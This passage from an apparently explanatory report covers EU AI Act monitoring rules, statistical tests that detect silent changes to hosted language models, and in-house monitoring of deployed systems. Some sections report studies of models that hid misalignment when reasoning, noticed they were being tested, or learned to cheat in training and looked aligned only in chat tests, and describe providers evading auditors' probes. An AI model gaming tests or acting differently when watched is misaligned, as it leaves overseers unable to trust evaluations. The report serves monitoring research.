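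The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. A document on IPEX, a platform that EU parliaments use to exchange information, lists them as under preparation, and CERRE still called them forthcoming in June 2026. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Further guidelines will supplement this draft, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider can use the draft to work out whether its hiring tool is high-risk, but not whether an update to that tool requires a new assessment.

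### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I products. The EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments enter into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
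| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The date for monitoring is less clear than the table suggests. The postponement covers the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not Article 72, the monitoring article, which is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats monitoring as compulsory for certain Annex I products from 2 August 2026. That reading follows the dates literally, but it is hard to apply because neither the rules that make a product high-risk nor the requirements against which its provider would monitor it are in force yet.

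The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This avoids sudden costs for existing products, but it also gives the provider a reason to leave an old tool unchanged, even when retraining would make it fairer.

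It is unclear how this applies to an older system that keeps learning. Another recital treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the exemption for planned learning depends on a conformity assessment, which the older system never had. Its provider could argue that the design stays the same when the weights change, and an authority could reply that a large enough change in behaviour is a change of design. Guidelines should settle this before December 2027.

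### Flexible guidance or a binding template

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of compulsory elements, by 2 February 2026. The amended version keeps the plans compulsory but requires the Commission to issue only guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

The EU's stated reason for the change is that it lets providers design monitoring to suit their own organisations. A summary of the original proposal on the Austrian Parliament's website also describes the change as giving more flexibility. There is a good argument for flexibility, because providers learn about outcomes at different speeds. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, while an employer may need a year to judge whether someone was a good hire, and never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The same set of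 measures would suit neither well. The Commission can also revise guidance more easily than a binding act when new kinds of system appear.

The case for detailed, binding rules on monitoring plans is stronger when providers assess themselves. A company could write a vague plan to "review performance regularly", choose overall accuracy as its only measure and never notice that results for one group had worsened. Most Annex III systems would be released without an outside assessor seeing the plan. An authority could challenge the plan later, but might have to argue each time about what "proportionate" monitoring means. If plans came in different formats, it would also be harder for the authority to compare ten hiring tools and find the one whose provider had stopped checking for bias.

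A short binding list would probably have been better. It could require every provider to state what it measures, for which groups, how often and against what baseline, where the outcome data comes from, and what result leads to action. Providers would still choose the measures and limits, and the Commission could give examples for each industry in guidance. A careless provider could fill in the list badly, but an official could at least see that the schedule was missing or that nobody had agreed to supply the outcome data.

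The amended text also does not make clear how voluntary the template is. Article 72 lets makers of medical devices and certain other products add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plan. On the European Commission's page, the wording of that option still includes "using the template". The template may therefore be more binding on companies that already have a monitoring system than on those that don't. If the template appears on the last permitted day, providers of new Annex III systems will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

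## Tests that detect a changed model from outside

Under the AI Act, providers do most of the monitoring of their own systems, but outsiders can check a hosted model by sending it the same requests at different times and comparing the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early and widely discussed comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered these versions as separate snapshots, so the researchers already knew that the models differed and wanted to find out how.

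| Task for GPT-4 | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Count numbers with a certain property | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answers directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a prompt designed to defeat safety rules | Answers directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey | Gives an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
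| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exactly right | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Easy programming problems | Code works as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. On the prime numbers, for example, it rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

### Different answers or lost ability?

The first version of the study used only 500 numbers, all of them prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that this did not test mathematical ability. A model that calls every number prime would score 100% and one that calls every number composite would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded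 that all four model versions were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the scores in the table. The results support the objection for June, when GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite. The objection fits the March version less well, because that version scored 84%, and a model that gave the same answer every time would have scored 50%. In March, GPT-4 usually followed the instruction to reason step by step and wrote 638 characters on average. In June it wrote about four, often just "No".

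*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes what a model can do from how it responds to a particular prompt. The June version may have kept the ability but needed a differently worded prompt to show it. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour on certain prompts.

In the June programming tests, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when the researchers submitted it directly. Once they removed the marks, the share of working answers rose from 10% to 70%, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code, so a company's product that ran the answers automatically would still have broken.

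Chen and colleagues also asked each version of GPT-3.5 the survey questions twice. The two answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers differed between the versions. The repeats made it possible to estimate how much of the 27% was due to chance.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal statistical test. An auditor sends 25 prompts, such as unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, to two sources and collects about 250 answers from each. One is the service under test. The other can be the same service at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, a copy that the auditor runs.

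The software then compares answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts how many tokens or characters match. The test statistic, a form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

Suppose that two answers from March have 30 matching tokens on average, and so do two answers from June. If a March answer and a June answer also have 30 matches on average, D is 0. If they have only 22, D is 16. To judge whether 16 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 16 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

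The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models (watermarked models are altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern). The test could hardly distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected when a model was swapped for one from another family, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

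In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than $1. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that coauthor Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. The code and data are public, so others can check the result.

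This audit found departures from the published weights at a single point in time, so it does not show how often services change. The method can also detect change over time. It needs only text, so it works for closed models if someone has saved earlier answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that ranks each answer using a trusted copy of the model, but outsiders cannot obtain a copy when the weights are secret.

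### Log probabilities from a single letter

Frequent tests can be expensive. DailyBench, a project that ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces the cost to 14 cents a year for each model, at GPT-4.1's prices.

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the likeliest next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because requests run on different chips and alongside different traffic. The monitor therefore averages them over two periods and calculates

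S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

where the sum covers the n tokens that appeared in either period. If the average for "Hello" moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and the average for "Hi" from −1.5 to −1.1, S is 0.3. The monitor can again use shuffling to judge whether that is more than chance.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a higher statistic than an unchanged one, was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges for the letter "x" and the algebra questions overlap, so the new method's clearer advantage is cost, since the algebra questions would cost $332 a year. The new method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning, which the others usually missed.

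Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each unchanged model, so they flagged a change only when S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, where users might expect more stability.

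Nobody confirmed these changes, but the strict threshold makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the 37. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The bigger limitation is access, because only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

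### Prompts on which two answers tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a low-cost test for services that return only text. The test relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects among likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, a model normally always selects the most likely token, so a slight change to its weights leaves most answers the same. But if two tokens are tied, tiny variations in the calculation make the answer switch between them from one request to the next. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie and stops the switching.

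The researchers call such prompts border inputs. In a mathematical analysis, they found that as the temperature approaches zero, the test's signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for an ordinary prompt but grows without limit for a border input.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. For each later check it sends every prompt three more times, 15 requests in all, and calculates

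TV = ½ × Σ |share of each answer before − share now|

Suppose the reference for one prompt has 25 answers of "yes" and 25 of "no". If all three new answers are "yes", TV is 0.5. An unchanged model would give three identical answers by chance in a quarter of checks, so one prompt is not enough, and the monitor averages TV over five. The probability that an unchanged model gives three identical answers to every one of the five prompts is only about 1 in 1,000.

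This method reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered open-weight models, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. Model Equality Testing reached at most 0.88 and cost $67.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 live endpoints every day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI recorded one of the changes in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This is the best evidence that any of the three methods works on a live service, because the company recorded the cause independently of the test.

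The method does not work everywhere. In a larger search, the researchers found border inputs for at most 78% of 131 endpoints. They had no success with two OpenAI models on Amazon's service, which hid the reasoning that came before the answer. They also left out expensive endpoints, so their results provide little evidence about the most expensive models.

The costs of the three methods are easier to compare alongside the time each needs to collect a new sample:

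| | Model Equality Testing | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text answers | Log probabilities | Text answers and control of temperature |
| Requests in a new sample | 250 | 10 | 15 |
| Length of each answer | Up to 50 tokens | 1 token | 1 token |
| Requests each hour | 25 | 1 | 15 |
| Cost per year | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Time to collect the sample | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |

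### How small a change in behaviour a test can detect

A change in the response to "x" does not show whether a model has become more willing to help with a crime. Kaplan (2026) measures such tendencies directly in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and states the smallest change the measurement can detect.

Kaplan's probe set has 30 questions that test whether a model declines chances to gain resources or influence that its task does not require, and 30 that test whether it accepts human oversight. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. The set also has 35 harmful requests that test whether the model refuses. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not.

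Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test. Every model answered every probe twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 model versions, the measured difference on the resources questions was typically about 3 percentage points in either direction, and the signed average was 0.6 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

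The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

On the resources questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, 6.5 to 8 points when it didn't, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions. A better model for labelling answers would help little, because most of the noise came from the tested models.

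To create drift of known strength, Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that contained subtly harmful advice. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in aligned answers to the resources questions, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
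| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Kaplan found that Qwen still passed testing when it reasoned before answering, even after training on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful. The same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning switched off. Letting the model reason for 256 tokens hid about four-fifths of the drift. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026, and other companies make similar changes to save time or money. Kaplan's results suggest that such a change could expose behaviour that tests with full reasoning had missed, so providers should test with both full and reduced reasoning.

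The experiment used two small models and deliberately harmful training data, and Kaplan has not yet used the test to catch a provider's unannounced update. The 3-point figure is optimistic for tests on different days, because the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The test would need to be much larger for rare behaviour. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

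Kaplan also describes how Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan notes that studies of this kind do not report the smallest difference they can detect, which makes the size of the reversal hard to interpret.

### A change, its cause and its importance

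A test may establish that a system changed without showing what changed or whether it matters. The evidence for each of these is different, as four cases from these studies illustrate:

| Case | Did it change? | What changed? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's code, 2023 | Yes, between two snapshots | Formatting, and more correct code | Yes, for software that runs the answers directly |
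| Mistral 7B on Together AI, 2026 | Yes | The whole model, according to the changelog | Unknown without tests of the customer's task |
| A DeepHermes model on the provider Chutes, 2025 | Yes | Probably the tokenizer, since the probabilities stayed the same | Probably little |
| ChatGPT-5, two months apart | The measured behaviour did | Unknown | Probably, if the result holds up |

Tests that are cheap to run detect changes well, but they cannot distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different chips. A large statistical difference also need not mean worse answers, since two services can fail the same problem in quite different ways. When Gao and colleagues compared their measure with accuracy on programming problems, differences in one explained only about 39% of the variation in the other.

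Chauvin and colleagues sensibly propose using their hourly test as an alarm that prompts a more thorough examination. A hospital could test a hosted chatbot's medical answers after each alarm instead of every hour. It would still need occasional full tests, because some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a one-token test might miss a change the provider made to end long answers sooner at busy times.

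A monitor also has to test the product that people use. Chauvin and colleagues report that in 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system prompts. A test of xAI's API could have missed these incidents if the API did not use the altered prompts.

### Changes that affect few requests

Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so even the letter "x" may reveal it. A new filter or routing rule may affect only requests about one subject. If it affects a share q of requests, the probability that n random probes include at least one of them is

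P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that a change affects 1 request in 10,000. With 1,000 random probes,

P = 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The auditor therefore has about a 90% chance of never seeing the change. Raising the chance of hitting at least one affected request to 95% would take about 30,000 probes. Those probes would include only about three affected requests on average, too few to move an overall score, so someone would have to notice that those particular answers were wrong. Yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would give about 1,000 affected answers daily.

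Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 was much more common, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began. If the system had routed each request independently, a border-input check with 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including a misrouted one. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the chance would have been 93%. Even if the check had included a misrouted request, one unusual answer among 15 might not have raised an alarm.

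Auditors are more likely to find a fault if they know which subjects to test. Suppose the filter affects 1 in 50 questions about medicines. An auditor who sends 150 such questions has a 95% chance of including at least one that the filter affects. But the auditor needs a reason to suspect medicines, such as complaints from users, much as someone must foresee a problem to include a useful field for it in a schema. Neither random probes nor a sensible choice of subjects is likely to find a fault that appears only after a secret phrase, as with a deliberately planted backdoor.

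### Providers that recognise the probes

A dishonest provider could identify an auditor's requests and send them to the old model. One-letter prompts that arrive every hour and ask for a single token would be easy to spot. The provider could also store old log probabilities and return them when the same prompt came back. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing answers to every possible prompt would need too much memory, and that inconsistent treatment could leave traces elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation. These obstacles may deter a large company, but they do not let an auditor prove that the answers came from the model everyone else uses.

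Border inputs make it harder to prepare answers in advance, because each auditor can find private ones by trial and error. A prompt that is a border input for one model is no more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model. The requests still look unusual, but an auditor can disguise them by using ordinary questions, several accounts and irregular times, though this costs more.

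Providers can also obstruct a test without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Chauvin and colleagues give no evidence that OpenAI did this to stop monitors. At the same prices, the longer answers would raise the yearly cost of their test from $0.14 to only about $1.70. Contract terms may be a greater obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that could discourage independent tests.

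A provider that cannot recognise individual probes can still train its model on the kind of question that auditors use, so Goodhart's law still applies. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) with a model that had learned to cheat during training. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

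Models may also recognise tests by themselves. Two judge models rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. On 11% to 15% of probes, the unmodified Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Drift was no lower on the most test-like questions about resources than on the others. This does not rule out an effect on drift, since nearly all the probes looked like tests.

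If auditors replace their questions regularly, a change in the score might come from the new questions rather than the model. They could measure this effect by running both the old and new sets on the same snapshot of the model before retiring the old set. Organisations that use the model in their own work can also base probes on real requests, which a provider would find harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

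## Monitoring by the organisations that run the system

The organisation that runs an AI system can see what real users ask, how the system responds and sometimes what happens afterwards, while an outside tester sees only how it answers the tester's own questions. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect such evidence from use, but this is hard to do well.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, asked practitioners about the difficulties. The US standards agency, NIST, published their findings in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from at least ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

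| Category | Question | A difficulty they report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers are often missing |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Users ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
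| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may appear in no incident report |

This evidence shows what practitioners find difficult more reliably than it shows how common each difficulty is. The organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops, and their search for papers ended in June 2025, before that summer's faults in Claude. The attendance is uncertain because the figures for the three workshops add up to 216, but the appendix also gives a total of more than 250.

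### What practitioners find difficult

Suppose a travel insurer uses an assistant built on a hosted language model to handle claims. The assistant reads each claim, then pays it, rejects it, asks for another document or passes it to a member of staff. The insurer needs a baseline to compare later results with, and a threshold for how far performance may fall before someone acts. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure whether organisations had set baselines. The model card could supply a baseline only if its tests involved similar claims, so the insurer will probably have to measure its own.

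That requires ground truth, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference data as a barrier. A customer whose claim the assistant wrongly rejects may appeal two months later or never, and one it overpays will probably not complain.

The evidence is also split across separate logs. The host's servers record the model version, the insurer's software records the payment, and a call centre records the complaint. Staff cannot reconstruct what happened to a claim unless these logs share a claim number and a consistent clock. Groups of agents are even harder to follow, because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

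Joining the logs makes them more useful but also more intrusive, since a travel claim may describe an illness. A company may need consent to share such data legally, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing altogether. Removing names does not always protect people, because the times and details of their activity can still identify them. Summaries protect them better but can hide the individual failures that an investigator needs to see.

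No single organisation has complete information about the system. The model's developer may not know that the insurer uses the model for claims, and the insurer cannot inspect the weights. Managers may not know which AI tools their staff use, because some employees consult chatbots through personal accounts.

Cost is another obstacle, especially when people must review answers or an agent's task has many steps. Some participants doubted that customers would pay extra for monitoring. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve a field study. In health care, where the case for monitoring is strong, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA.

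### What an organisation can track

The insurer could watch six kinds of evidence, which arrive at different speeds:

| Evidence | What it reveals | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of claim, missing or corrupted data | Hours to days | A change in the right answer when claims look the same |
| Outputs | More rejections, longer answers, fewer referrals to staff | Hours to days | Whether the new decisions are correct |
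| Real outcomes | The error rate | Weeks to months | Cases that nobody follows up |
| Actions and tool calls | Payments, searches of customer files, failed steps | Seconds | Harm from an action that the rules allow |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Days to months | People who do not notice an error or give up |
| Incidents | Serious harm and how it happened | After the harm | Near misses and small, widespread losses |

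If a court ruling entitles more passengers to compensation, claims will look the same and the assistant will keep deciding them as before. Only outcomes and complaints can show that many of its rejections are now wrong. If the assistant starts opening the files of customers who have made no claim, the log of its tool calls can show this at once, before any customer could know.

Complaints can reveal a new problem, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. One participant in NIST's workshops expected users to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The insurer should therefore also check a random sample of claims, including those nobody has questioned.

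The organisation should also count errors separately for different groups. Suppose 2% of claims are in Portuguese, and their error rate rises from 5% to 30% while the rate for the rest stays at 5%. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, which could easily look like chance. Leest and colleagues warn that failures often occur in such small parts of the data and don't show up in overall figures.

### Regression tests between versions

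When the insurer can choose whether to install a new version, it can first test that version on a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that an organisation runs on each new version to check whether anything has stopped working. Unlike an outsider, the insurer can build the set from its own past claims and include the correct decision for each.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for designing systems around language models, propose a simple measure of how much two versions differ:

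D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, asking a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the next version produces a different type. The organisation estimates D as the share of regression cases whose type of outcome changes.

Suppose the insurer runs 200 past claims through both versions. The new version rejects six claims that the old one paid and pays six that the old one rejected. Total payments and rejections stay the same, so a chart of totals would not show these changes. But D is 12 in 200, or 6%, and staff have 12 specific claims to examine. Abbas and colleagues point out that a change is not necessarily a failure, because the new decisions may be better.

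D does not measure changes within one type of outcome. If the old version correctly states that customers have 30 days to appeal and the new one states 60, both count as answers, so D is zero. The insurer must score the content of the answers separately. It should also run the old version twice to measure chance variation. If the two runs differ on 4% of claims, a D of 6% is much weaker evidence that the new version behaves differently.

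A regression set also becomes dated as conditions change, so Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both the permanent set and a fresh set from the changed conditions. Their framework is conceptual and they report no experiments, so its measure is a sensible starting point but is unproven.

### A small trial with seven Claude models

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest how to use such results to decide whether to accept an update. The organisation writes a "production contract" that lists what the model must do, groups its tests by risk, and blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. Their example, for an assistant that writes software, requires more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, 100% of structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent an improvement in one group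 from hiding a decline in another.

They tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts about logins, data checks and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface and ran each one three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that another program might not expect.

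Most of these differences are between models with different names, so they are not silent updates. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but its answer the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Chishti and colleagues suggest the infrastructure may have changed silently. Chance is at least as plausible, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and the web interface had no fixed version to compare.

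Five runs reveal little about occasional failures. If a model gets a task wrong 10% of the time, the probability that it passes five independent runs is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

This model would therefore often pass a threshold of "no security violations". Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and cannot say how much of a model's behaviour 25 prompts cover. The trial shows that a small team can find differences that matter to its own software, but it doesn't show how often updates cause harm or whether the proposed controls prevent it.

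To test an update before release, an organisation must also be able to postpone it. A fixed snapshot allows this, but the model behind an alias may change before the tests run, in which case they can only limit the damage.

### How many cases a test needs

To find out whether errors have become more common in real use, the insurer can compare two periods. The number of independent cases it must check in each is approximately

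n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, the accepted chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 7%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

If staff can check 100 claims a week, the comparison takes 22 weeks after the rise, and as long again beforehand to establish the baseline. Larger rises are much easier to detect, while rare errors are much harder:

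| Rise in error rate | Checked cases in each period | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | About 4 weeks |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 22 weeks |
| 0.5% to 0.7% | 23,400 | About 4½ years |

An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a week could gather enough cases in days, but it would still have to pay people to check them.

Organisations usually watch more than one number, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose that the insurer makes 50 checks every week, for different countries, kinds of claim and measures of quality. If nothing ever changes and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms in a year is

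50 × 52 × 0.05 = 130

If the checks are independent, only about one week in 13 will pass without a false alarm. Leest and colleagues report that practitioners call this "alert fatigue", in which staff receive so many unhelpful warnings that they may overlook a real one.

A stricter limit of 0.1% on the false-alarm rate for each check reduces the expected number of false alarms to 2.6 a year. But the test for a rise from 5% to 7% then needs about 4,800 cases in each period instead of 2,200. The insurer can avoid some of this increase by making fewer checks and applying the stricter limit only to errors that would do serious harm.

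### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Looking at the results before the 22 weeks are up could reveal terrible decisions sooner, but an ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst has chosen the number of cases in advance. Repeating the test after every few claims and stopping at the first bad result makes a false alarm more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with data that never changed in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The ordinary method kept false alarms within its 10% limit for a single look, but with repeated looks the rate quickly exceeded the limit.

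Their alternative allows the analyst to look after every case. It raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + ε

U is an upper estimate of the error rate under the original conditions. L(t) is a lower estimate of the average error rate since release, calculated after t checked cases. The tolerance ε is the increase in the error rate that the organisation will accept. The formula for L(t) is designed to hold at every t simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

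Suppose the assistant made errors on 50 of 1,000 claims before release, so U is about 6.5%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds when L(t) passes 8.5%. A chance run of errors in the first week will not trigger it, because L(t) is far below the observed rate when there are few cases.

The test does not raise an alarm at harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then distorted the images in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. A test that raised an alarm at any change in the images would not have distinguished this distortion from the others.

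The method makes few assumptions about how the world changes, but it needs the correct answers, though these can arrive late. It also needs an error score with a fixed maximum, a representative sample from before release, and independent cases. Hundreds of claims from one cancelled flight would not be independent, because the assistant may make the same mistake on all of them.

An error rate averaged since release also responds slowly to a late change. If the assistant has handled 10,000 claims with a 5% error rate and the rate then doubles, the average will not pass 7% until about 6,700 more claims have arrived, even if staff check every one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false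 alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps, so the limit for each test must be far stricter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that such methods also take longer, on average, to detect smaller rises in error.

### When the correct answers are missing

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing answers with estimates of the model's error. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. They use past cases with known answers to choose a threshold that separates probable large errors from the rest. Once the first model is in use, they raise an alarm if the share of cases with a predicted error above the threshold rises too far.

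The second model can be inaccurate as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones. On data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, in nearly all the simulated changes, at most about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms, though the share sometimes reached 40%.

The test's limit on false alarms assumes that the second model does not wrongly flag a larger share of all cases after release than it did before. Nobody can check this without the correct answers, which are unavailable in the situations the method is meant for. Amoukou and colleagues report that violations were small in their experiments, but do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly. The method also misses pure concept drift, such as the effect of the court ruling, because the second model receives only the inputs.

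A few correct answers make a more reliable method possible. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases and use people's labels to correct its bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on unchecked cases + (true rate − judge's rate on checked cases)

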